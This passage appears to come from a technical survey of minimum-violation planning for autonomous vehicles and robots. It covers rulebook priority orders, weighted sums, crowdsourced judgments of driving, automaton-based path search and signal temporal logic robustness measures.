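Both methods require the designer to settle every conflict in advance, by a ranking or a weight. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, relax this requirement. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and used the method on its cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some of them. Each rule $r$ assigns a run $x$ a number $r(x) \ge 0$ for how badly $x$ breaks it. Run $x$ is at least as good as run $y$ if

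$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is a higher-ranked } r' \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

One run is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. If the rulebook ranks all its rules in a single line, this is the lexicographic order. Otherwise, two runs can be incomparable because neither is at least as good as the other.

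Suppose the car's rulebook ranks the rule against crossing the line above the rules about keeping a gap and not holding up traffic, but does not rank those two against each other. Waiting and squeezing past are then both better than crossing the line. Waiting violates the hold-up rule more than squeezing past does, but violates the gap rule less, so the two runs are incomparable and the car may do either.

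| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Strict order: line, gap, hold-up | wait |
| Line first, then gap and hold-up with equal weights | squeeze past |
| Single sum with equal weights | cross the line |
| Rulebook: line first, gap and hold-up unranked | wait or squeeze past |

Giving the gap and the hold-up equal rank would not settle which plan is better, because under the definition only a strictly higher rule can excuse a worse score. The designer has to merge them into one rule, for instance by adding them with positive weights. Censi and colleagues allow this change and two others, which are adding a priority between two rules and adding a new rule below all the existing ones. They prove that none of the three reverses a preference already in the rulebook. A regulator could therefore fix the priorities that concern safety and liability, and each manufacturer could fill in the rest. For planners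 that need a complete ranking, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) states that any rulebook can be extended to a total order without contradicting it, and that whatever is best under the extended order is also best under the original.

The nuTonomy rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, even minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups.

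### Replacing an order with one number

Most optimisation software and most learning agents work with a single number, so it matters whether a weighted sum can reproduce a strict order. It can if the violations are whole numbers with a known maximum. Suppose there are $n$ classes, the most important first, and the cost $v_i$ in each class is a whole number from 0 to $M$. Give class $i$ the weight $(M+1)^{n-i}$:

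$$F(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(M+1)^{n-i}.$$

To check that this works, take two runs with costs $v$ and $v'$ that first differ in class $k$, where $v$ is lower. The difference there is at least 1, so class $k$ adds at least $(M+1)^{n-k}$ to $F(v') - F(v)$. In every lower class $v$ can be worse by at most $M$, so together these classes take away at most

$$M \sum_{i=k+1}^{n} (M+1)^{n-i} = (M+1)^{n-k} - 1.$$

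At least 1 is left over, so the run that comes first in lexicographic order always has the lower sum. Runs with identical costs have identical sums.

The weights work like place values in ordinary numbers. For the car, $M$ is 9 and the weights are 100, 10 and 1. The weighted totals are 009 for waiting, 060 for squeezing past and 300 for crossing, which are the rows of the table read as three-digit numbers.

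When each rule is either kept or broken, $M$ is 1 and the weights are powers of two. Chang and colleagues score driving systems this way, weighting each rule by 2 raised to the number of rules below it. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) uses the corresponding ranking, in which a run that keeps every rule comes first and a run that breaks only the least important rule comes second.

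The designer has to know $M$ beforehand. If the van's driver stays away for 61 seconds, the penalty is 61 for waiting and 60 for squeezing past, so the car squeezes past. Many people would prefer this, but the order is no longer strict. Large maxima also cause rounding errors. With a dozen classes and penalties of up to 1,000 in each, the top weight is about $10^{33}$, but standard double-precision arithmetic represents every whole number exactly only up to about $9 \times 10^{15}$, so differences in the lower classes would disappear.

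If violations can take any value in a range, no choice of weights reproduces a strict priority order. Suppose two rules have violations between 0 and 1, written as a pair with the more important rule first, and the weights are $W$ and 1. A strict order ranks (0, 1) as better than $(\varepsilon, 0)$ for every positive $\varepsilon$. The weighted sum does so only if $W\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, so whatever $W$ the designer chooses, it ranks the pairs wrongly when $\varepsilon$ is less than $1/W$.

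No real-valued function, however complicated, represents the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) cites this result, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954. To see why it holds, suppose a function $u$ did represent the order. For each value $x$ of the first violation, $u(x,0)$ would be less than $u(x,1)$, which leaves an interval between them. Intervals for different values of $x$ could not overlap, since every pair with a smaller $x$ comes before every pair with a larger one. Each interval would contain a rational number, so each $x$ would need a different one. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of $x$ but only countably many rational numbers.

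Penlington and colleagues avoid this problem by changing the weights during planning, so that each rule's weight shrinks towards zero relative to the weight of the rule above it. The weighted sum eventually ranks any two runs correctly, but how long this takes depends on the runs. The alternative is to round violations into a few bands, which makes them whole numbers again.

### How people judge driving

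How well a strict order describes what people want is partly an empirical question. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They showed videos of two drives through the same scenario to 65 annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, who chose the more reasonable drive. The annotators gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. The researchers combined these answers into one preferred drive for each pair, and the median annotator agreed with that preference 84.1% of the time.

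Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. It could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because one drive passed too close to a vehicle on the left and the other too close to a vehicle on the right. People sometimes still preferred one drive in these pairs, and in one case 11 of 14 annotators chose the same drive. The rulebook matched the crowd on 78.9% of the pairs it could rank.

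For a full comparison, Helou and colleagues used a small decision tree, trained on the data, wherever the rulebook gave no answer. They also trained a logistic regression, which amounts to a weighted sum of the 14 violation scores with weights chosen to fit the crowd, and a random forest, which is more flexible and much harder to interpret. These are the percentages of pairs on which each model matched the crowd:

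| Model | All pairs | Pairs split 60–40 or closer | Pairs with over 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| Fitted weighted sum | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Random forest | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |

The rulebook and the weighted sum performed almost the same overall, although the weighted sum had the advantage of being trained on this crowd's answers. The weighted sum did better where people nearly all agreed, but results varied by about three points between test splits, so that difference may not mean much.

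In one pair, the first drive went far too close to a vehicle on the right and the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranks staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so it ranked the first drive higher, but all 14 annotators preferred the second. In another pair, one drive hit a vehicle and the other hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, and 29 of 34 annotators agreed, but the fitted weights and the random forest both ranked hitting the person as better. About 14% of the pairs involved a collision, so the models' training data included plenty of examples. However, the videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which may have made the annotators' answers less reliable in those cases.

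Chang and colleagues tested a new set of 19 rules on the same answers. They sorted the rules into seven groups and ranked the groups, leaving out passenger comfort and progress towards the destination because of limits in the data. The ranking matched the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. They then kept the most safety-critical group on top and let the order of the other four vary between scenarios, which raised the match to about 86%. That figure is probably too high, because four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, there are only about 18 pairs per scenario, and they seem to have measured each order on the same answers they used to choose it.

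The reordering makes sense in one scenario, however, where several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default ranking favours swerving to keep clear of them, but most annotators wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that rules should distinguish violations the car causes from those others cause.

The exact wording of a rule can also matter. Judging whether a car was on the correct side of the road by its centre instead of its whole outline changed 69 preferences and reduced agreement with the crowd by two points.

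Researchers can also learn from how people drive. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) fits the parameters of its rules to recorded human driving instead of tuning them by hand, and does not need examples of accidents. This avoids asking people to judge videos, but ordinary driving contains few serious violations, so it offers little evidence about which one people would choose.

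### Strict priority or exchange rates?

The main advantage of a strict order is that nobody has to decide how many scratched bumpers are as bad as a broken leg. It is also easy to inspect, because the car's choice between two runs depends on the highest-ranked rule on which they differ. Lower rules cannot override higher ones, so Censi and colleagues point out that designers can let a car learn its lower rules from local driving without putting safety at risk, even if someone has tampered with the data.

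The drawback of this guarantee is that a trivial gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* gives the example of costs (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where a strict order ranks the first pair better because of a difference of 0.001. Uncertainty makes this worse, since even a one-in-a-billion chance of touching the line outweighs a delay of an hour that is sure to happen. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* deals with this by counting only the risk above a set threshold. Helou and colleagues suggest something similar for cases like the one where all 14 annotators disagreed with their rulebook. They would ignore a violation of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data.

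A ranking can also contain a moral judgement that is easy to miss. In one of Censi and colleagues' tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the road, about 12 metres ahead and one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. With one rule covering all collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the designers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, where the crash would be faster, and it would have done so however large the difference in speed.

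Weights avoid this kind of extreme result, but someone has to choose how much each violation counts against the others, and fitting the weights to data can produce a car that would sooner hit a pedestrian than a vehicle. Weights also depend on the scenario, but this objection is weakened by the fact that priority orders do too. Chang and colleagues would let an ambulance on duty put progress above some road rules, and would rank keeping a safe distance higher for a car with failing brakes.

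When costs are bounded whole numbers, a strict order is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights differ greatly from one priority level to the next, so the two sides disagree mainly about how large those differences should be. The limited crowdsourced evidence suggests weighting hitting people far above everything else, with smaller differences among rules about clearance and lanes. Prioritized safety specifications can express this by ranking a few classes of rules and using weights within each class. The designer still has to decide where to divide the classes.

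### A car that is already over the line

Suppose the car has been over the line for two seconds. It can pull back in at once and pass close to the van for four seconds, or stay out for one more second and keep the full gap. The violation totals are (2, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 0), respectively. Both include the two seconds already spent over the line, so, as with the delivery robot's first wet step, those seconds do not affect the choice under a strict order, a weighted sum or a rulebook. All three methods therefore work the same way after the violation as before it.

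This guidance is not always good. If the line rule strictly outranks the gap rule, and the gap rule outranks the hold-up rule, the car pulls in beside the van. It would do so even if it then had to spend a minute closer to the van than the gap rule allows. With equal weights, the car stays out for the extra second.

If the line rule is instead all-or-nothing, both options have already broken it, so they tie in the first class and the choice depends on the gap. The car stays out, which is reasonable, but once it has passed the van, the line rule gives it no reason to return to its lane. An agent with several ranked all-or-nothing rules is better off than the delivery robot with its single rule, because it can still try to keep the rules it has not yet broken.

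Some graded scores have a milder form of the same problem. By default, Chang and colleagues score clearance from other vehicles by the largest shortfall at any moment of the run. Once a car has passed one vehicle at 20 cm, passing ten more at 30 cm adds nothing to its violation score. When they added up all the shortfalls instead, only six preferences changed across the Reasonable Crowd dataset. But the annotators were comparing complete drives, and nobody asked them what a car should do next when it had already come too close.

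## How does a planner find the route with the least violation?

Once violations are scored and ranked by priority, a planner can compare any two runs. Even a small building allows far too many runs to compare one by one, so most planners search a graph for the shortest path, measuring length by violation instead of distance.

### Pairing places with automaton states

The planner starts with a graph of the robot's movements, whose nodes are places and whose edges are possible moves. Each place has a list of the propositions true there, and each move has a travel time. The planner then forms the product of this graph with the rule automata that have added transitions for skipped steps, pairing every place with every automaton state. Each edge of the product combines a move with the automata's resulting transitions, and its weight is the violation they add, followed by the travel time. As Wongpiromsarn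 and colleagues explain, the run with the least violation is the shortest path in this product.

For example, suppose the delivery robot must stay dry and must sign in at a desk before it enters a store room, but the desk stands in a puddle. A wet step has a penalty of 1, and a step in the store room without signing in has a penalty of 2. Both rules are in the same priority class. From the start, the robot can reach the hall in 2 seconds or the desk in 3. The desk is 3 seconds from the hall, the hall is 2 seconds from the store room, and the store room is 2 seconds from the goal.

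The automaton for the water rule has one state, so it adds penalties but no nodes. The automaton for the sign-in rule has two states after the designer deletes its sink, so the hall, the store room and the goal each appear twice in the product.

Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths, repeatedly takes the cheapest node it has reached but not yet processed and extends the path from there. Here each cost is a pair, violation first and seconds second, and the algorithm compares pairs in lexicographic order:

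| Step | Node processed | Cost so far | New nodes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start, not signed in | (0, 0) | hall, not signed in (0, 2); desk, signed in (1, 3) |
| 2 | hall, not signed in | (0, 2) | store room, not signed in (2, 4) |
| 3 | desk, signed in | (1, 3) | hall, signed in (1, 6) |
| 4 | hall, signed in | (1, 6) | store room, signed in (1, 8) |
| 5 | store room, signed in | (1, 8) | goal, signed in (1, 10) |
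| 6 | goal, signed in | (1, 10) | none |

The robot wades to the desk, signs in and reaches the goal after 10 seconds with a violation of 1. The direct route would take 6 seconds, but its violation is 2.

The routes to the hall show why the planner needs the product. The robot can get there dry in 2 seconds or through the puddle in 6. A search on the floor plan alone would keep only the dry route, because it is faster and avoids the puddle, and the robot would then incur a violation of 2 at the store room. The product keeps both routes because they differ in whether the robot has signed in.

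If the designer ranks the water rule strictly above the sign-in rule, each cost becomes a list of three numbers. The direct route then has cost (0, 2, 6) and the route by the desk has cost (1, 0, 10), so the robot goes straight to the store room. Dijkstra's algorithm still works because no edge has a negative cost and adding the same cost to two paths does not change which is better. It also requires costs that add up along the path. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* notes that this makes such searches unsuitable for robustness, which may depend only on the worst moment of a run.

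### Building the graph by random sampling

MVRRT\*, the planner of Reyes Castro and colleagues, builds a graph of places from random samples because a car on an open road has no ready-made one. It extends RRT\*, a motion-planning algorithm that grows a tree of drivable paths and keeps improving it.

In each iteration, MVRRT\* picks a random state of the car, meaning a position and a heading. It then looks at the earlier samples within a distance of

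$$\gamma \left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d},$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the number of dimensions (three for this car) and $\gamma$ is a constant. For each of these neighbours it computes the fastest drivable curve to the new sample. If the curve hits no obstacle, the planner adds the corresponding edges to the product. It then gives each new node the predecessor with the least total violation, using travel time to break ties. Finally, it "rewires" the tree by checking whether any of the neighbours now has a better route through the new sample.

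Reyes Castro and colleagues prove that the planner's route converges to the best one, with probability 1, as the number of samples goes to infinity. Their proof uses a chain of small overlapping balls along the best route. With enough samples, every ball contains at least one, and samples in adjacent balls are close enough for the planner to connect them. The theorem gives no guarantee of how good the route will be after any particular amount of computing time.

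The search radius shrinks as the samples become denser, but slowly enough that the expected number of neighbours grows in proportion to $\log n$. Connecting two samples can require an edge for every pair of automaton states, so an iteration takes $O(m^2 \log n)$ time, where $m$ is the number of states in the combined automaton. $m$ can become very large because combining rules multiplies their numbers of states. Ten rules with two states each give 1,024 combined states and about a million pairs.

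### Simulated cars and a golf cart

The tests of MVRRT\* avoid this problem because each of their rules needs only one state. A simulated Dubins car, which drives at a constant speed and has a limited turning circle, travelled on roads with stationary obstacles. The most important rule was to keep off the sidewalk, and the next was not to cross solid centre lines. A third class contained rules against driving in the wrong direction, with a weight of 1 per unit of time, and crossing dotted lines, with a weight of 10 per crossing.

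With no rules, the planner found a route that used the sidewalk and took 88.3 time units. With the sidewalk and direction rules, the route took 122.3 time units, and the car pulled back into its lane between two obstacles. When the researchers added the rule about dotted lines, the car stayed out of its lane until it had passed both obstacles. This route had a violation of 84.1, compared with 87.4 for the route that pulled back in between them.

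Two further tests show how much the answer can change with more computing time. In one, the violation fell from (0, 0, 28.3) after 60 seconds to (0, 0, 1.6) after 120. The second route was much longer, at 215.8 time units, but the car drove in the wrong direction only briefly, while turning into a lane. The planner's guarantee holds only for infinitely many samples, and in this test stopping after 60 seconds would have given a route with about 18 times the violation.

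In the other test, the violation fell from (0, 2, 48.1) to (0, 1, 25.17), so the car crossed one solid line instead of two. The paper is inconsistent about how long this took. Its text gives 15 seconds for the first route and about 300 for the second, while the figure caption gives 20 and 120. The caption also lists three crossings of dotted lines on the second route, which at 10 each would total 30, more than the reported 25.17.

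The team also ran MVRRT\* on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart used a prepared map to locate lanes and sidewalks, and two laser range finders to detect obstacles. As the cart moved, the planner discarded parts of the graph that the cart could no longer reach, and it kept adding samples until the violation of the best route nearly stopped changing. The cart travelled at about 10 km/h. On one drive it moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car. It then returned to its own lane, even though the road curved to the right and cutting through the oncoming lane would have been fastest.

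### Doing without the automata

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues show how to avoid the product when every rule has the form "always *P*", where *P* combines propositions about the current situation and the next one using only "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". Each rule must also be stutter-invariant, which means that repeating a situation in a run never changes whether the run keeps the rule. "Always not *wet*" meets both conditions, as do rules about collisions, clearance, staying in lane and crossing a line.

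The planner can check such a rule by looking at only two consecutive situations, so it can calculate the violation for each move separately and use it as the weight of the corresponding edge in the road graph. If a situation breaks the rule whatever comes next, the violation is the time the car spends in it. If only the change from one situation to the next breaks the rule, as when a car crosses a line, the violation is 1. The best route is then the shortest path in the road graph itself.

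This amounts to setting $m$ to 1 in the formula for MVRRT\*. Each new rule adds only one check per edge, whereas adding a rule with two states to a combined automaton would double its size. Planning with rules so takes about as long as ordinary motion planning plus the time for these checks, which is useful for a car that has to replan continually in traffic.

The drawback is that these rules cannot take into account where the robot has already been. The sign-in rule does not have the required form, because the move from the hall to the store room is the same whether or not the robot has been to the desk. The designer could make "signed in" part of the robot's state, but the graph would then need two copies of each place, which reintroduces the product.

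### An office with closed doors

The planner of Lahijanian and colleagues keeps the automaton and plans on two levels. The upper level splits the floor plan into cells, forms their product with the rule automaton and looks for the path with the least distance to satisfaction. If paths tie, it chooses the one it estimates is easiest to drive. The lower level tries to follow this path by growing a tree of random motions that the robot can physically perform. The planner uses the successes and failures of these attempts to update its estimates of how difficult each region is, so the upper level can choose another path if the robot cannot get through.

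The researchers tested this on a simulated car-like robot in a building with four offices and a conference room. Regions 0 to 3 were in the offices and region 4 was in the conference room. Missing a required region, or entering a forbidden one, cost 1 for regions 0, 2 and 4, 2 for region 3 and 3 for region 1. The doors to regions 0 and 1 were closed, so the robot could not fully satisfy any of its three tasks. For the third task, obstacles also blocked the corridors. The planning times are averages over 50 runs:

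| Task | What the robot did | Distance to satisfaction | Seconds, doors known | Seconds, doors unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order | visited 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | 4.13 | 23.17 |
| Visit 1 then 3, or 0 then 4 | visited 4 | 1 | 2.36 | 9.69 |
| Avoid 3 and 4 until 2, then visit 1 and 3, or 0 | crossed 4, visited 2 and stopped | 2 | 2.66 | 7.69 |

The last column shows the runs in which the robot did not know which doors were closed and had to get close to a door to find out. Each time it found one closed, it braked to a stop and planned again from there, averaging four plans per task. For the first task, the successive plans had distances of 0, 0, 1 and 4. The robot eventually did as well on each task as it had with full information, but the total planning time was roughly three to six times as long.

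### Sharing out air traffic

Minimum-violation planning is harder for a whole fleet because the number of possible combinations grows with every vehicle. In *Minimum-Violation Traffic Management for Urban Air Mobility*, Bharadwaj, Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider air taxis and cargo drones over a city. They divide the airspace among control centres called vertihubs. Each hub receives requests to land, take off or pass through, and each request has a timer representing the remaining fuel. The most important rule is that no timer may run out. Lower-priority rules cover the capacity of landing sites, the number of aircraft in a hub's airspace, and landing aircraft where they asked to land.

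Each hub can plan for its own requests, but the hubs use an auction to decide which of them handles each request. A hub works out how much violation a request causes by planning with and without it. The hubs then take the request that causes the most violation and give it to the hub that can handle it with the least, if that reduces the violation. Otherwise, they try the request that causes the next most violation.

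Since every transfer reduces the total violation, the auction must eventually stop. The final allocation is never worse than the initial one, but it may not be the best. The auction moves one request at a time, so it can miss an improvement that requires two hubs to swap requests.

In a simulation with six hubs and ten requests, four rounds reduced the violation of the most important rule from 11 to 0, while violations in the second class stayed at 2. Planning for all hubs together did not finish within 10 minutes even on the smallest problem, which had three hubs and at most five requests.

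The researchers also varied how many requests the hubs considered at once. No timers ran out in these tests, so the violations are all in the second class:

| Requests per batch | Total violation | Seconds per batch and hub |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 63 | 32.5 |
| 15 | 56 | 161.9 |

Looking further ahead reduced the violation by about a fifth, but every five additional requests made planning about five times slower. Larger batches also require the hubs to receive requests earlier, which may not be possible when people book on demand.

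### What remains costly

Later research applied minimum-violation planning to robot actions (2014), road networks (2016) and on-demand transport (2017), as cited in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026). The main obstacles are still large sets of rules, moving traffic and tasks that never end.

Complicated tasks on large maps can produce very large products. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, planned errands on a New York road network with 378,040 nodes. The full product for their hardest case would have had about 54 million nodes and 2.4 billion edges. Their planner creates nodes only as the search reaches them, but a search without guidance still took 2,957 seconds.

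Kamale and colleagues reduced this to 270 seconds with A\*, a search method that favours nodes that seem close to the end. A\* is sure to find the best route only if its estimates of the remaining cost are never too high. They scaled up their estimates to save time, and here the route cost was 21% higher than the best. Their planner also combines the route's length and the penalty for changing a task into one total, instead of putting violation first. With penalties of 3 and 5 and route costs in the tens of thousands, it would replace one task with another to save a trivial distance.

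In moving traffic, the best route may change before the car has followed it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* tests a planner with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner sorts violations into bands, combines them into one number and improves randomly sampled manoeuvres instead of searching a graph. Each plan covers 3 seconds and took an average of 0.38 seconds to compute.

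The usual alternative is to minimise violation of the top rule, hold that result fixed, then minimise violation of the next rule, and so on. This took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. The faster method is still too slow for real driving at the test's settings because the simulated car needed a new plan every 0.2 seconds.

The planner also assumes that other road users will keep moving at their current speed. In one scenario, the car was about to cross a junction when a waiting driver pulled out in front of it, forcing it to brake hard. The planner made a new plan in response, but it had not allowed for this beforehand.

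For tasks that go on forever, such as patrolling a building, the planner looks for a path followed by a cycle the robot can repeat forever. Adding up violations works poorly here, since a cycle with one wet step and a cycle with ten both have an infinite total. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* avoids infinite totals by rewarding whole formulas, but it treats each formula as either satisfied or violated, with nothing in between. *Receding Horizon Control Based Online Motion Planning with Partially Infeasible LTL Specifications* (2020) instead assigns an infinite penalty for breaking a hard rule and a graded penalty for breaking a soft one. Its planner repeatedly plans a short way ahead, so it can update the route as the robot learns more about its surroundings.

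### Planning again after a violation

When a robot replans, it starts a new search from its current place and automaton state. After a violation, the search can still distinguish better continuations from worse ones unless the automaton is in its sink state.

Suppose the delivery robot has entered the store room without signing in. An ordinary automaton for the sign-in rule is now in the sink, so a search from there will fail. An automaton that skipped the bad step instead is still in the state "not signed in". Each further step in the store room adds another 2 to the violation, so leaving sooner keeps the total lower. The planner should not return the automaton to its initial state every time it replans, because a robot that had already signed in would then have to sign in again.

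The third office test is an example. After the robot had crossed region 4 and reached region 2, it found the last door to region 0 closed. It had already broken its instructions, but the planner could still compare the remaining options. Giving up on region 0 would add 1 to the distance, whereas missing region 1 would add 3, so the robot gave up on region 0 and stopped. The air-traffic rules also still guide the planner after a violation. Once an aircraft's timer reaches zero it stays there, and each further delay counts as another violation, so the hub can still limit violations by landing the aircraft quickly.

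In the office test and the golf-cart trial, the planner chose the violation in advance. Neither experiment included a robot that broke a rule by accident, such as by skidding into water. After an accidental violation, the calculation is the same if the planner has the robot's position and the automaton's state, but that state can depend on how the planner interprets what has already happened.

Under the rule about the one-off flood alarm, a robot might plan a dry route after the alarm and then skid into a puddle. If the planner recalculates the minimum-cost repair of the whole run each time, it can treat the alarm as erased and let the robot keep wading. If it instead keeps the automaton in the state "alarm has sounded", the skid adds 1 to the total cost, and so does every later wet step. This total can be higher than the level of unsafety, but it favors routes that take the robot out of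 the water.

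## Can a run satisfy a rule to a degree?

In the methods described so far, a formula such as "always not *wet*" returns only true or false, and the planner computes a penalty, outside the logic, for the steps that would have to be removed or changed. Another approach makes the formula itself return a number or one of several ranked values when it is evaluated on a run. For the delivery robot, 4 cm of water could then count as a worse violation than 1 cm.

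### Rules about measured quantities

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with comparisons of the form $p \ge 0$, where $p$ depends on measured quantities. If $d$ is the depth of the water in centimetres, "dry" becomes $-d \ge 0$. For a car that must leave a gap of one metre, $p$ is the gap in metres minus 1. STL has the same operators as LTL, but they can have time limits, as in "eventually, within ten seconds".

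Each comparison already contains a number, the value of $p$. Robustness carries that number up through the whole formula. In the standard version, space robustness, the score $\rho(\varphi,k)$ of a formula $\varphi$ at step $k$ follows these rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(p \ge 0,\,k) &= p(k)\\
\rho(\text{not } \varphi,\,k) &= -\rho(\varphi,k)\\
\rho(\varphi \text{ and } \psi,\,k) &= \min\{\rho(\varphi,k),\,\rho(\psi,k)\}\\
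\rho(\varphi \text{ or } \psi,\,k) &= \max\{\rho(\varphi,k),\,\rho(\psi,k)\}\\
\rho(\text{always } \varphi,\,k) &= \min_{k' \ge k} \rho(\varphi,k')\\
\rho(\text{eventually } \varphi,\,k) &= \max_{k' \ge k} \rho(\varphi,k')\\
\rho(\varphi \text{ until } \psi,\,k) &= \max_{k' \ge k} \min\Big\{\rho(\psi,k'),\, \min_{k \le k'' < k'} \rho(\varphi,k'')\Big\}
\end{aligned}$$

"And" takes the lower of the two scores because both parts have to hold. "Always" works like a long "and" over the remaining steps, and "eventually" like a long "or". A negative score means the run breaks the rule. The size of the score is how much the measurements would have to change to reverse the verdict. A car that comes no closer than 1.4 m to a parked van scores +0.4 on the gap rule, and one that gets as close as 0.7 m scores −0.3.

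The delivery robot's depths were 0, 4, 1, 0, 2 and 0 cm. "Always dry" therefore scores the minimum of 0, −4, −1, 0, −2 and 0, which is −4.

### The worst moment hides the others

The −4 comes entirely from step 2, and the score would have been the same if the robot had stayed dry from then on. So when the robot is standing in 4 cm of water, going straight on and taking the detour both score −4, and it will skip the detour for any positive $g$, just as it did with the rejecting sink. The only difference is that deeper water still lowers the score. A route through 6 cm would score −6, so the robot has a reason to avoid it, but further puddles of up to 4 cm don't change the score.

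The same thing happens between requirements, because "and" also takes the minimum. If the robot must stay dry and keep to a speed limit, but is speeding by 3 km/h, the joint score is still −4 and slowing down does not improve it. Comparing centimetres with kilometres per hour is also arbitrary. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 mm from a wall and keep the temperature at 18 degrees or more. A score of −20 could mean that the robot is 2 cm too close to the wall or that the room is 20 degrees too cold.

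A planner that keeps replanning can avoid some of this, because each new plan starts at the current step. Once the robot has moved from 4 cm of water into 1 cm, its plans no longer include the deepest point. Going straight on then scores −2, because of the second puddle, and stepping out onto dry floor scores −1. But while the robot is at the deepest point of its route, every plan includes that point, so all plans tie and the score can't guide the planner's choice.

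Some planners need a score that changes smoothly, and they replace the minimum with an approximation in which every step has some influence:

$$-\frac{1}{\nu}\log \sum_k e^{-\nu\,\rho(\varphi,k)}.$$

This does not help much. With $\nu = 10$, the robot's two later wet steps lower its score by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ cm.

To make later steps count properly, one can add violations up or time them. Here are the robot's three options at step 2 again, where "one more wet step" means staying in the same 4 cm of water:

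| Measure over the whole run | Straight on | One more wet step, then the detour | Detour at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space robustness | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total depth (cm) | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Number of wet steps | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Longest unbroken spell in water (steps) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All the measures except the first favour the immediate detour. They rank the other two options differently, and which ranking is right depends on why the designer wanted the robot to stay dry. If each wet step soaks the parcel a little more, the number of wet steps is a sensible measure. If the danger is that water reaches the motor, the deepest point may be all that matters, and then it is correct to leave out the later puddles, as space robustness does. A designer who cares mainly about the deepest point could use total depth to break ties.

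### Size and duration in one score

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, by Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, proposes a score that depends on both the size of a violation and how long it lasts. Their running example is a car that has to leave its lane to pass a broken-down vehicle. Two possible paths cross the lane boundary by the same distance, but one returns to the lane afterwards and the other stays out. Space robustness gives both paths the same score on the lane rule.

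The new measure looks ahead from each bad step $k$ to the end of the unbroken violation that the step belongs to. Writing the size of a violation as a positive number $|p|$, the score of the step is

$$-\max_{\tau}\left(|p(k+\tau)| + w\,\frac{\tau}{K}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is a number of steps ahead within that violation, $K$ is the length of the plan in steps and $w$ sets how much duration counts. A small $w$ makes the planner reduce the size of violations, and a large one makes it shorten them. "Always" then takes the minimum over all steps, as before.

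Suppose $w$ makes each further step in the water count as much as 1 cm of depth. Staying in the puddle for one more step now scores −5, against −4 for the immediate detour, so the robot has a reason not to linger. Going straight on still scores −4, because its next step is only 1 cm deep, and 1 + 1 is less than 4. If each further step counts as much as 5 cm, going straight on drops to −6 and the robot takes the detour. The second puddle has no effect in either case because it is a separate, smaller violation. The measure therefore gives an agent a reason to end its current violation but, if the planner scores the whole run, no reason to avoid later violations that are less bad than the first.

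Halder and colleagues tested this on 21 hand-made paths around the broken-down vehicle, starting from two moments. At the second, the car was already out of its lane, and space robustness gave the same score to all 11 paths that turned back towards the lane. The smoothed version gave almost the same score to nine of them. A measure of duration alone did worse, because it singled out only the three paths on which the car returned fully to its lane. The new measure separated the paths well at both moments, as did two others that average violations over time.

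They also tried the measures at a busy simulated junction, where the car first had to pull aside for an ambulance. With the duration-only measure, the car drove off the road and did not come back, probably in part because each plan covered only three seconds. Whenever the car could not get fully back into its lane in that time, every path scored equally badly. With the new measure, it moved aside quickly and obeyed the lane rule again after about 45 of its 70 plans. According to the paper, it also turned back with space robustness, but its score on the lane rule stayed negative.

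These are some of the few experiments on what a vehicle does after it has broken a rule, but they cover only one junction and one set of hand-made paths. The team also ran all the measures on 1,750 traffic scenarios, but reported only computing times for these runs. Scoring one path on the lane rule took 1.64 microseconds with the new measure and 0.87 with space robustness, and total planning time rose from 355 to 377 milliseconds.

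### Rounding violations into bands

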